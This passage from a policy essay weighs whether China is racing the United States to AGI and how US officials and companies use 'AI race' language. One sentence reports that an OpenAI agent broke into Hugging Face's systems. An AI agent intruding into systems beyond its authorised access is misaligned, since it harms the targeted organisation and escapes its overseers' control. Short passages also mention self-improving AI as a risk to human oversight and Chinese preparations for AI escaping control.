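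The second premise is the weakest, because if every mention of "new generation AI" counts as a mention of AGI, nothing Chinese leaders write about AI could count against the theory. None of the passages that Jamestown quotes from the AI Plus plan contains 通用人工智能, the Chinese term for AGI, yet Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". The plan's benchmarks are for adoption. Jamestown is right, however, that adoption and AGI are compatible goals, which some sceptics overlook.

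Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue the opposite. They report that most influential policy advisers in China see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Top leaders have not made AGI a national priority, and it is unclear whether they even want it. They do want growth that depends less on cheap exports, and AI can help with that well before it reaches human level. Kyle Chan took a similar view in his testimony to Congress, listing adoption, efficient models and robots as China's priorities. An interviewee at Harvard Kennedy School's Rajawali Institute said more bluntly that model performance and AGI "are not the end game – diffusion is".

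The sceptics have to explain why the Chinese state funds AGI institutes and why the term keeps appearing in its plans. Their best answer is that the government funds almost every promising technology, so a laboratory or a phrase in a five-year plan is weak evidence of a special commitment to AGI. One sceptic, Ó hÉigeartaigh, also wants the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety, which is easier to defend if China isn't racing. CSET's researchers use their findings to call for more American spending on monitoring Chinese science, which is the work they do.

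Both sides accept that Beijing wants strong models and wide adoption, but they disagree about which it would prioritise if it had to choose. The sceptics have better evidence on this question, because the government has set numerical targets and deadlines for adoption but none for AGI. Liang met Premier Li Qiang in early 2025 to discuss that year's work report, and the final text promised "extensive application" of large models and AI-enabled phones. Neither that meeting nor Liang's later one with Xi led to a public commitment to fund DeepSeek's work on AGI.

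### Wanting AGI, expecting it soon and racing to build it

Many arguments about China's intentions fail to distinguish between wanting AGI, expecting it soon, and racing to build it. A government can want AGI without expecting it soon, as many governments want fusion power. It can also expect AGI soon and prefer to let others pay for the first version. Racing means spending money or taking risks that a government would otherwise avoid, in order to build AGI before a rival.

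Chinese developers clearly want AGI, and some now act as if they expect it within a few years. Z.ai, for instance, is spending most of the money from a large fundraising on a two-year research plan. It is less clear whether they are racing to get there. They compete hard with one another and with American companies, but much of that competition is for customers. In June 2026, Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist at the internet company Tencent, called the contest "a long-term game" (Deng 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). Tencent was behind at the time, so he had an incentive to see it that way.

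There is a fairly good case that the Chinese government wants AGI, at least as a distant research goal, but there was little sign before 2026 that its leaders expected it soon. ChinaTalk's Believer argued that Chinese concern about existential risk shows belief in very powerful AI, since nobody fears a technology they think is impossible. The argument is sound, and the *Qiushi* essay strengthens it. But people can fear a technology without expecting it soon, and the essay gives no date.

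The evidence that Beijing is racing to be first is weak. Baidu showed a version of its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and license it before offering it to the public. A government in a hurry would probably have shortened the wait. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition", although an official would say this to foreigners in any case. The Five-Year Plan mentions winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition", but this refers to technology as a whole.

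China's support for open-weight models is also hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive advantage. The 2026 work report promises to support open-source AI, and an American company can download DeepSeek's models the day they come out. If Chinese leaders thought that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest, they should worry about giving away the steps towards it. This evidence would be stronger if China were ahead, because a developer that trails by several months gives its rivals little they don't already have and gains users and goodwill.

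### Could a shortage of chips hide a willingness to race?

Chinese leaders may talk about adoption and efficiency because they lack the chips to build enormous data centres, even if they want AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the Chinese approach to both "industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus", so even analysts who think adoption comes first see it as partly forced. But American Affairs, a policy journal, warns against assuming that China is settling for less, since its government may sincerely prefer to spread AI through the economy.

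ChinaTalk's Believer thought that China would build clusters of 100,000 chips if it had the chips. The Skeptic replied that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but had scattered them among small data centres that often stood idle. However, many of these chips were probably H20s, and 100,000 H20s have the computing power of only about 15,000 H100s. China therefore had less compute for training than the Skeptic's count suggests, though this doesn't explain why so many chips went to small data centres.

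How a government allocates scarce chips shows more about its priorities than how many it has. A government racing to AGI would concentrate the best chips in a few places and give them to its strongest developers, even if hospitals and factories had to wait. One that put adoption first would spread them around or rent them out cheaply. The Five-Year Plan has elements of both. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes plans to connect data centres in a national network, stop local officials from building wasteful ones, and move organisations onto large public clouds. She cites a cloud adoption rate of about 28 percent in China, against about 60 percent in the United States, because many Chinese state companies and agencies still run their own computers. Planners also want to explore the "ultra-large" computing clusters that a race to AGI would require, while lowering the cost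 of compute for small companies, which could wait if AGI were the priority.

Beijing's decision to restrict imports of the H20 in 2025, despite the shortage, is more informative. A government that expected AGI to decide the balance of power within two or three years would be very unlikely to turn away chips that its developers wanted. A government that expected AGI in ten or fifteen years might willingly restrict imports, because it could have its own supply by then. The decision is therefore strong evidence that Beijing was not racing to reach AGI within a few years, but only weak evidence against a longer race.

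Nvidia's better H200 chips began to reach China in the summer of 2026, and how they are allocated offers a new test of Beijing's priorities. If officials direct them to one or two developers for very large training runs, the shortage was probably holding back a government that wanted to race. If they go to cloud companies that rent them to whoever pays, adoption was probably the real priority. Alibaba could also build a large cluster on its own initiative, so the key evidence of a government push would be an official order, a dedicated budget or a decision to take chips away from other users. ChinaTalk likewise wrote that it would change its view if the government or major investors "started radically centralizing resources" and changed their public tone.

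### What changed in 2026

Around the start of 2026, many specialists expected China to focus on AI adoption that year. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer expected Beijing to try to turn its AI progress into economic growth, and worried that the effort might cause social unrest. The Five-Year Plan in March mostly confirmed the expectation about adoption. In June, Chan again discussed the different US and Chinese strategies in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*

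Views of the companies changed more. In June, Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reported that Chinese developers were pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. By autumn, their leaders were discussing it routinely. Yao of Tencent called it "a very plain idea", and Z.ai wanted its next model to train itself completely. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reported that Tang called it a critical path to AGI and also a risk to human oversight. In September, Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, interviewed a dozen specialists and presented the idea that China wasn't "AGI-pilled", or convinced that AGI was coming, as one that experts had insisted on "for a long time". In November, jacquesthibs judged that Chinese AI companies had become convinced about AGI but not about superintelligence.

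Officials also began to write more about losing control of AI. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) described policymakers' preparations. In October, Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) noted that the latest version of Beijing's AI safety framework warns that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after the *Qiushi* essay appeared, and said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting gives few details.

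These changes make it harder to argue that Chinese leaders see AI only as a tool for industry. They give much less support to the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI, because the *Qiushi* article calls for emergency systems, international rules and continued human control of AI. But the article doesn't propose slowing down, and it supports leaving companies room to experiment. A target or budget for AGI in the government's next annual work report, due in March 2027, would be the first sign that the leadership's priorities had changed along with its worries.

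## How the assessments fed the language of a race

Years before DeepSeek existed, people in Washington commonly described AI development as a race that either the United States or China would win. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, dates this language to 2017, when China's State Council announced its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that compared the contest with the space race.

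### Race language before DeepSeek

Sam Altman made one of the earliest specific claims in 2017, when he warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the government should give OpenAI billions of dollars to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". Researchers who looked for such a project in 2025 still found no sign of one.

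Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, used China as an argument against regulation. In 2018 senators questioned him about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. He warned them that restricting American work on facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind Chinese competitors. Defence companies wanted the government to spend more. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that the country that put new technology into warfare fastest would win. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million contract in 2022. The lobbying may not have caused the increase, since military officials had their own reasons to want AI.

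President Biden's advisers mainly wanted to slow China down. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that the administration's every move on AI "was calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". In California, a 2024 bill proposed to require safety tests of powerful models. Its opponents, whose website was paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

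People were already using the race to argue for military spending, chip controls and lighter regulation before the DeepSeek shock. On January 21, 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* with the words "America Must Win the AI War". DeepSeek had released R1 only the day before, so he almost certainly wrote it without the model in mind.

### What the DeepSeek shock added

DeepSeek gave people making these arguments a well-known rival to point to. Nine days after R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban trade in AI technology with China. In February, a Democrat and a Republican in the House proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, and in April a House science subcommittee held a hearing called "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive". The Department of Homeland Security later barred DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies,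 according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Keeping DeepSeek off government computers doesn't require a belief in a race, since the risk to government data is reason enough.

Vice President JD Vance made the broader argument at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said. He also warned other governments about cheap technology that authoritarian states subsidise and export, giving 5G equipment as an example. He didn't name DeepSeek, but he was speaking three weeks after R1's release, and his audience almost certainly recognised the reference.

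The White House was then collecting comments for a national AI strategy, until March 15. Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* presented OpenAI's reply as a plan to keep the United States ahead of China. The reply mentioned China more than 30 times, by Transformer's count, and invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules for training data. OpenAI cited DeepSeek as a sign that the American lead was narrow and shrinking, and compared the risk of relying on DeepSeek's models with that of relying on Huawei. It wrote that without the policies it wanted, "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI", a line that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke quote in The Wire China.

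*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) analysed all 10,068 comments that the White House published. The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to discard 485 unserious or vague comments and sort the other 9,583 by author and outlook. Only 16 came from large technology companies, and 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms. The other 9,318, or 97 percent, came from private citizens, universities, trade groups, companies outside technology and others. The researchers also read 45 submissions themselves. They concluded that the technology industry stressed American leadership, national security and innovation, while civil society cared more about trust, civil liberties and copyright.

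The study doesn't measure exactly how common race language was, because each comment could receive two of six labels and race language could lead to either of two. The instructions listed "compete with China" as a typical phrase of "accelerationists", who want fast development and few rules, and linked talk of a global AI race to "national security hawks". When the researchers compared Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, the two models chose the same outlook about 85 percent of the time, but both could have made the same mistakes.

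The companies agreed there was a race but disagreed about how to win it. Anthropic asked for stricter export controls and warned that the theft of a single frontier model could "collapse the export control regime". Meta argued that controls on open-weight models would help China. IBM, which also favours open models, wrote that restricting them would "only slow our ability to win this technological race". The goal of beating China therefore gave officials no basis for choosing between these proposals, because each company could say that its own would achieve it.

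In July 2025 the White House published its AI strategy, *Winning the Race*, which opens by claiming that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). The plan promised to remove regulatory barriers, as much of the industry had asked, and directed CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The administration declared a race before CAISI had published any evaluation of a Chinese model.

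Congress was using the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing, "Winning the AI Race", for which Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" instead of burdening developers with "European-style regulations". The paper argues that officials and companies use the race to limit regulation at home and to reduce international agreements to vague statements of principle. But the argument doesn't always work. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, even though a trade association leader had called the ban "important in the race against China".

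### Would any test result have weakened the race claim?

When CAISI found in September 2025 that DeepSeek trailed on most tests, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was much more careful, writing in a passage quoted by MeriTalk that including models in its evaluation did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known limitations.

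Eight months earlier, David Sacks had cited the opposite finding, that R1 was close to the best American models, to argue against Biden's AI safety rules. The table compares several such statements.

| Finding | Speaker | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| US "a couple years ahead", December 2023 | Raimondo | Don't let China catch up |
| R1 close to the American frontier, January 2025 | Sacks | Trump was right to cancel Biden's AI rules |
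| DeepSeek behind on most tests, September 2025 | Lutnick | America dominates and must keep its lead |
| Kimi K3 near the top of coding rankings, July 2026 | Sacks | Regulation could lose the race |
| GLM-5.3 no longer "safely" behind in hacking, November 2026 | House committee chairmen | Build American alternatives and stop illicit copying |

None of these speakers treated an assessment's result as a reason to doubt the idea of a race. That isn't necessarily dishonest, since a country can have reason to keep competing whether its rival is close or far behind, and some policies, such as protecting American companies from theft, make sense whatever the gap. But how fast American companies develop AI should depend on the gap. If China is years behind, they can spend a few more months on safety tests without losing their lead. An official who cites the race to oppose such tests should say how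 large a lead would change the conclusion, and none of the speakers did so in the quoted statements.

Officials also changed what winning meant. Under Biden, the aim was mainly to reach AGI first. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". Evidence that Beijing isn't trying to build AGI would weaken the claim that there is a race to AGI, but it would hardly affect the claim that there is a race for customers, because Chinese companies certainly want them. A race for customers can at least be measured, and sales, downloads and the number of countries using American chips are better evidence of who is winning it than a model's score in mathematics. CAISI's finding that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025 should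 therefore have worried Lutnick more than it seems to have done.

### The response to Kimi K3

The first reactions to Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, resembled those to R1. K3 topped coding leaderboards within a day. Well-known people had only about that long to learn about the model, and they fitted it into views they already held. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*, reported on July 17 that Sacks thought it showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, questioned why American companies were spending $1 trillion when Chinese ones spent so much less.

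*Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews commentary, also revived the Sputnik comparison but drew a different lesson from it. It argued that an American ban on Chinese models would put researchers in the United States at a disadvantage while the rest of the world kept using them. It pointed out that Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems that month.

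The White House responded more harshly to Moonshot's K3 than it had to DeepSeek's R1. In January 2025, Trump called DeepSeek's cheaper method "a positive". Six days after K3's announcement, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic and using banned chips. Soon afterward, *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026), an AFP report in Asharq Al-Awsat, described the president as under pressure to act and noted that many companies preferred Chinese models to more powerful but more expensive American ones.

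Testing had improved a great deal. CAISI took more than eight months to publish results for R1, but it and Britain's AI Security Institute published their assessment of K3 after a week, and private testers were just as quick. In the week after R1's release, officials and journalists had only DeepSeek's own scores, a voting website and Nvidia's share price to judge it by. By late July, they could see that K3 was near the frontier in some skills but not in hacking.

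The government tests covered only cyberattacks, however, and appeared after Sacks and Kratsios had spoken. They did little to soften official language, and in September the security agencies repeated the theft accusation more firmly. But the policy debate was more practical than in 2025, when people were still arguing whether DeepSeek's numbers were real. Chow lists three questions facing Washington that July: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to adopt American technology.

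### Huawei, drones and Chinese models

By November 2026, some members of Congress were more worried about American dependence on Chinese models than about China reaching AGI first. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote in a joint report on American companies' use of these models, "The United States has seen this movie before." In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned about equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The Chinese company DJI then sold cheap drones to police departments, farmers and power companies, and the federal government did not restrict new foreign-made drone models until December 2025.

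The chairmen argue that AI models are harder to trace than equipment because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The comparison is sound on this point, and it also explains why companies adopt Chinese technology despite official warnings. The committees' second finding is that cost, customisation and performance drive demand for Chinese models, and that the United States has no open-weight model to match them.

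The comparison with phone networks works less well for the risks. A phone network depends on its supplier for years of parts and updates, and the supplier could use those updates to spy. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs no further contact with the developer and can keep the old version even if Beijing bans new releases. The model might still contain hidden flaws or write insecure code, so companies should test it. A model is also easier to replace than network equipment. The chairmen say replacing one can take months, though Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, understood the report to mean that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

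The committees announced these findings under a stronger title, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). There is some evidence of a strategy behind the exports. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI system with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some developers have also begun requiring large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. But "addicted" implies that customers can't stop, and a company can change models much more easily than a rural carrier can replace its radio masts.

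### Sputnik and the missile gap

*Winning the Race* compared AI with the space race, saying that America had won that race and must win again. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957. Huw Roberts recalls in a RUSI commentary that within a year President Eisenhower had warned that a lasting gap in space technology would threaten American security and leadership, and the United States had founded NASA. Sputnik also made people worry about missiles, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could carry a warhead to the United States.

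In August 1958, US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles ready for use in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. They based this on what Soviet factories could build and had little evidence of what the factories were actually building. Many politicians and journalists concluded that the United States was falling behind and called this the "missile gap". In 1961, the Soviet Union had only about four operational launchers.

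Several people and institutions gained from the error. John F. Kennedy used the supposed missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 presidential election. The US Air Force, whose own estimates were among the highest, wanted more missiles, and its contractors wanted to build them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Eisenhower doubted the gap, partly because secret U-2 spy flights had found few missile sites. But the flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and he didn't want to reveal what they had seen.

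The first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had seen enough of the Soviet Union to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, yet the administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The correction came too late to affect the 1960 election, and it didn't remove the other reasons for building missiles, which included rivalry between the armed services and the belief that a large force would deter an attack.

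Some recent estimates of Chinese AI repeat the mistake of 1958 by treating what China could do as what it will do. In late 2025, officials projected that Huawei could make "a few million" of its 910C chips the next year. That was an estimate of capacity, and it now looks far too high. Some also claim that Beijing will race to AGI because it has the engineers and power stations.

The comparison also fails in other ways. The missile gap was an imaginary Soviet lead, whereas most American officials say that the United States leads in AI and that China is catching up. China's progress is real, and some American estimates of it were too low. Anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it, while in 1958 no American outside the government could check how many missiles the Soviet Union had. China's chips are harder to check, as Soviet missiles were, because a satellite photograph of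 a data centre does not show which chips are inside. Satellites also cannot show whether Chinese leaders want AGI.

### Who gains from race language

AI companies have the most obvious interest, and they have paid to spread the message. In 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In May 2026, *Wired* reported on payments to social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* identifies the group behind the campaign as Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to a political fund backed by major figures in American technology. It reportedly encouraged the influencers to promote American AI and discuss the risks Chinese progress might pose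 to jobs, data privacy and national security. Some of those risks are real, but viewers who don't know about the payments can't take the sponsors' interests into account.

By invoking China, officials gain attention and support for programmes they want anyway. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. Some officials also have links to companies that benefit. Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, and David Sacks has invested in Palantir, Amazon, Meta and xAI. These links don't show that either man doubts what he says, since a person who believes in a race may well choose to work for or invest in companies that want to win it.

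Officials can have reasons to understate Chinese capability as well as to exaggerate it. The Commerce Department's low figure for Huawei's chip production in 2025 helped its case for export controls, and Lutnick wanted to show that American AI was ahead. An official may therefore understate China's abilities and still talk of a race, which is one reason the language is so common, even among people who disagree about China.

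Analysts have interests as well. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that "the free world's very survival" was at stake, now runs a fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests in chips, energy and data centres. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the research centres RAND and CSET, which helped shape Biden's policy of containing China. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is also the main funder of Transformer, which published the criticism of that policy. The critics want more regulation and more cooperation with China, and both are easier to defend if there is no race.

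### The case for and against the language

The case for calling it a race holds even if China has no plan to build AGI. "Both governments treat leadership in AI as a national security priority," the Select Committee wrote, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026). Each government spends heavily on chips and tries to reduce its dependence on the other. Their companies' best models are months apart, so decisions made this year could affect who leads next year. Even a short American lead in hacking gives defenders some time to prepare. If AI systems learn to improve themselves, a lead of a few months might become impossible to close, so a government that waits for proof could act too late.

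The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) accepts that there is an AI race but sees it as a reason for more regulation, though it is usually cited as a reason for less. He describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, and is alarmed that neither faces meaningful regulation.

Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called his paper on the subject *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, denies that the main race is between countries. He and Loke argue in The Wire China that American companies are racing one another to AGI and using China to justify it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage objecting that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win." The passage adds that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of the race story is in the West, and that many of the prominent promoters stand to benefit.

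This is a strong objection to the claim that Beijing is racing to AGI, which has little evidence behind it, but a weaker one to the claim that the two countries are competing for chips, customers and military advantage. It has also become harder to apply to Chinese companies, because their leaders talked much more openly about AGI and self-improving AI in 2026 than they did when Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were writing.

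The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the race metaphor. They argue that AI, unlike a race, has no finish line, and that knowledge spreads so quickly that a leader's advances help its rivals advance too. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1 secret, but releasing the model showed that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and practical skill. America's advantage in compute depends on those chipmaking machines, so it may last much longer than its advantage in models.

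Much of the disagreement is over whether a short lead can become a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it can, even with self-improving AI, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. *Against racing to AGI* also questions whether the winner could dominate the losers, and recommends international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence. If these critics are wrong about self-improvement, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, but the leading country would also have the least time to check that its systems were safe.

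Both groups of critics fear that talk of a race could start one, because each country may take the other's precautions as preparations to win. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has already said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published *Winning the Race* in July 2025, and a Chinese participant there complained that the document's first line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Even so, on November 20, 2026, the day the House committees accused China of trying to get American companies addicted to its models, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.
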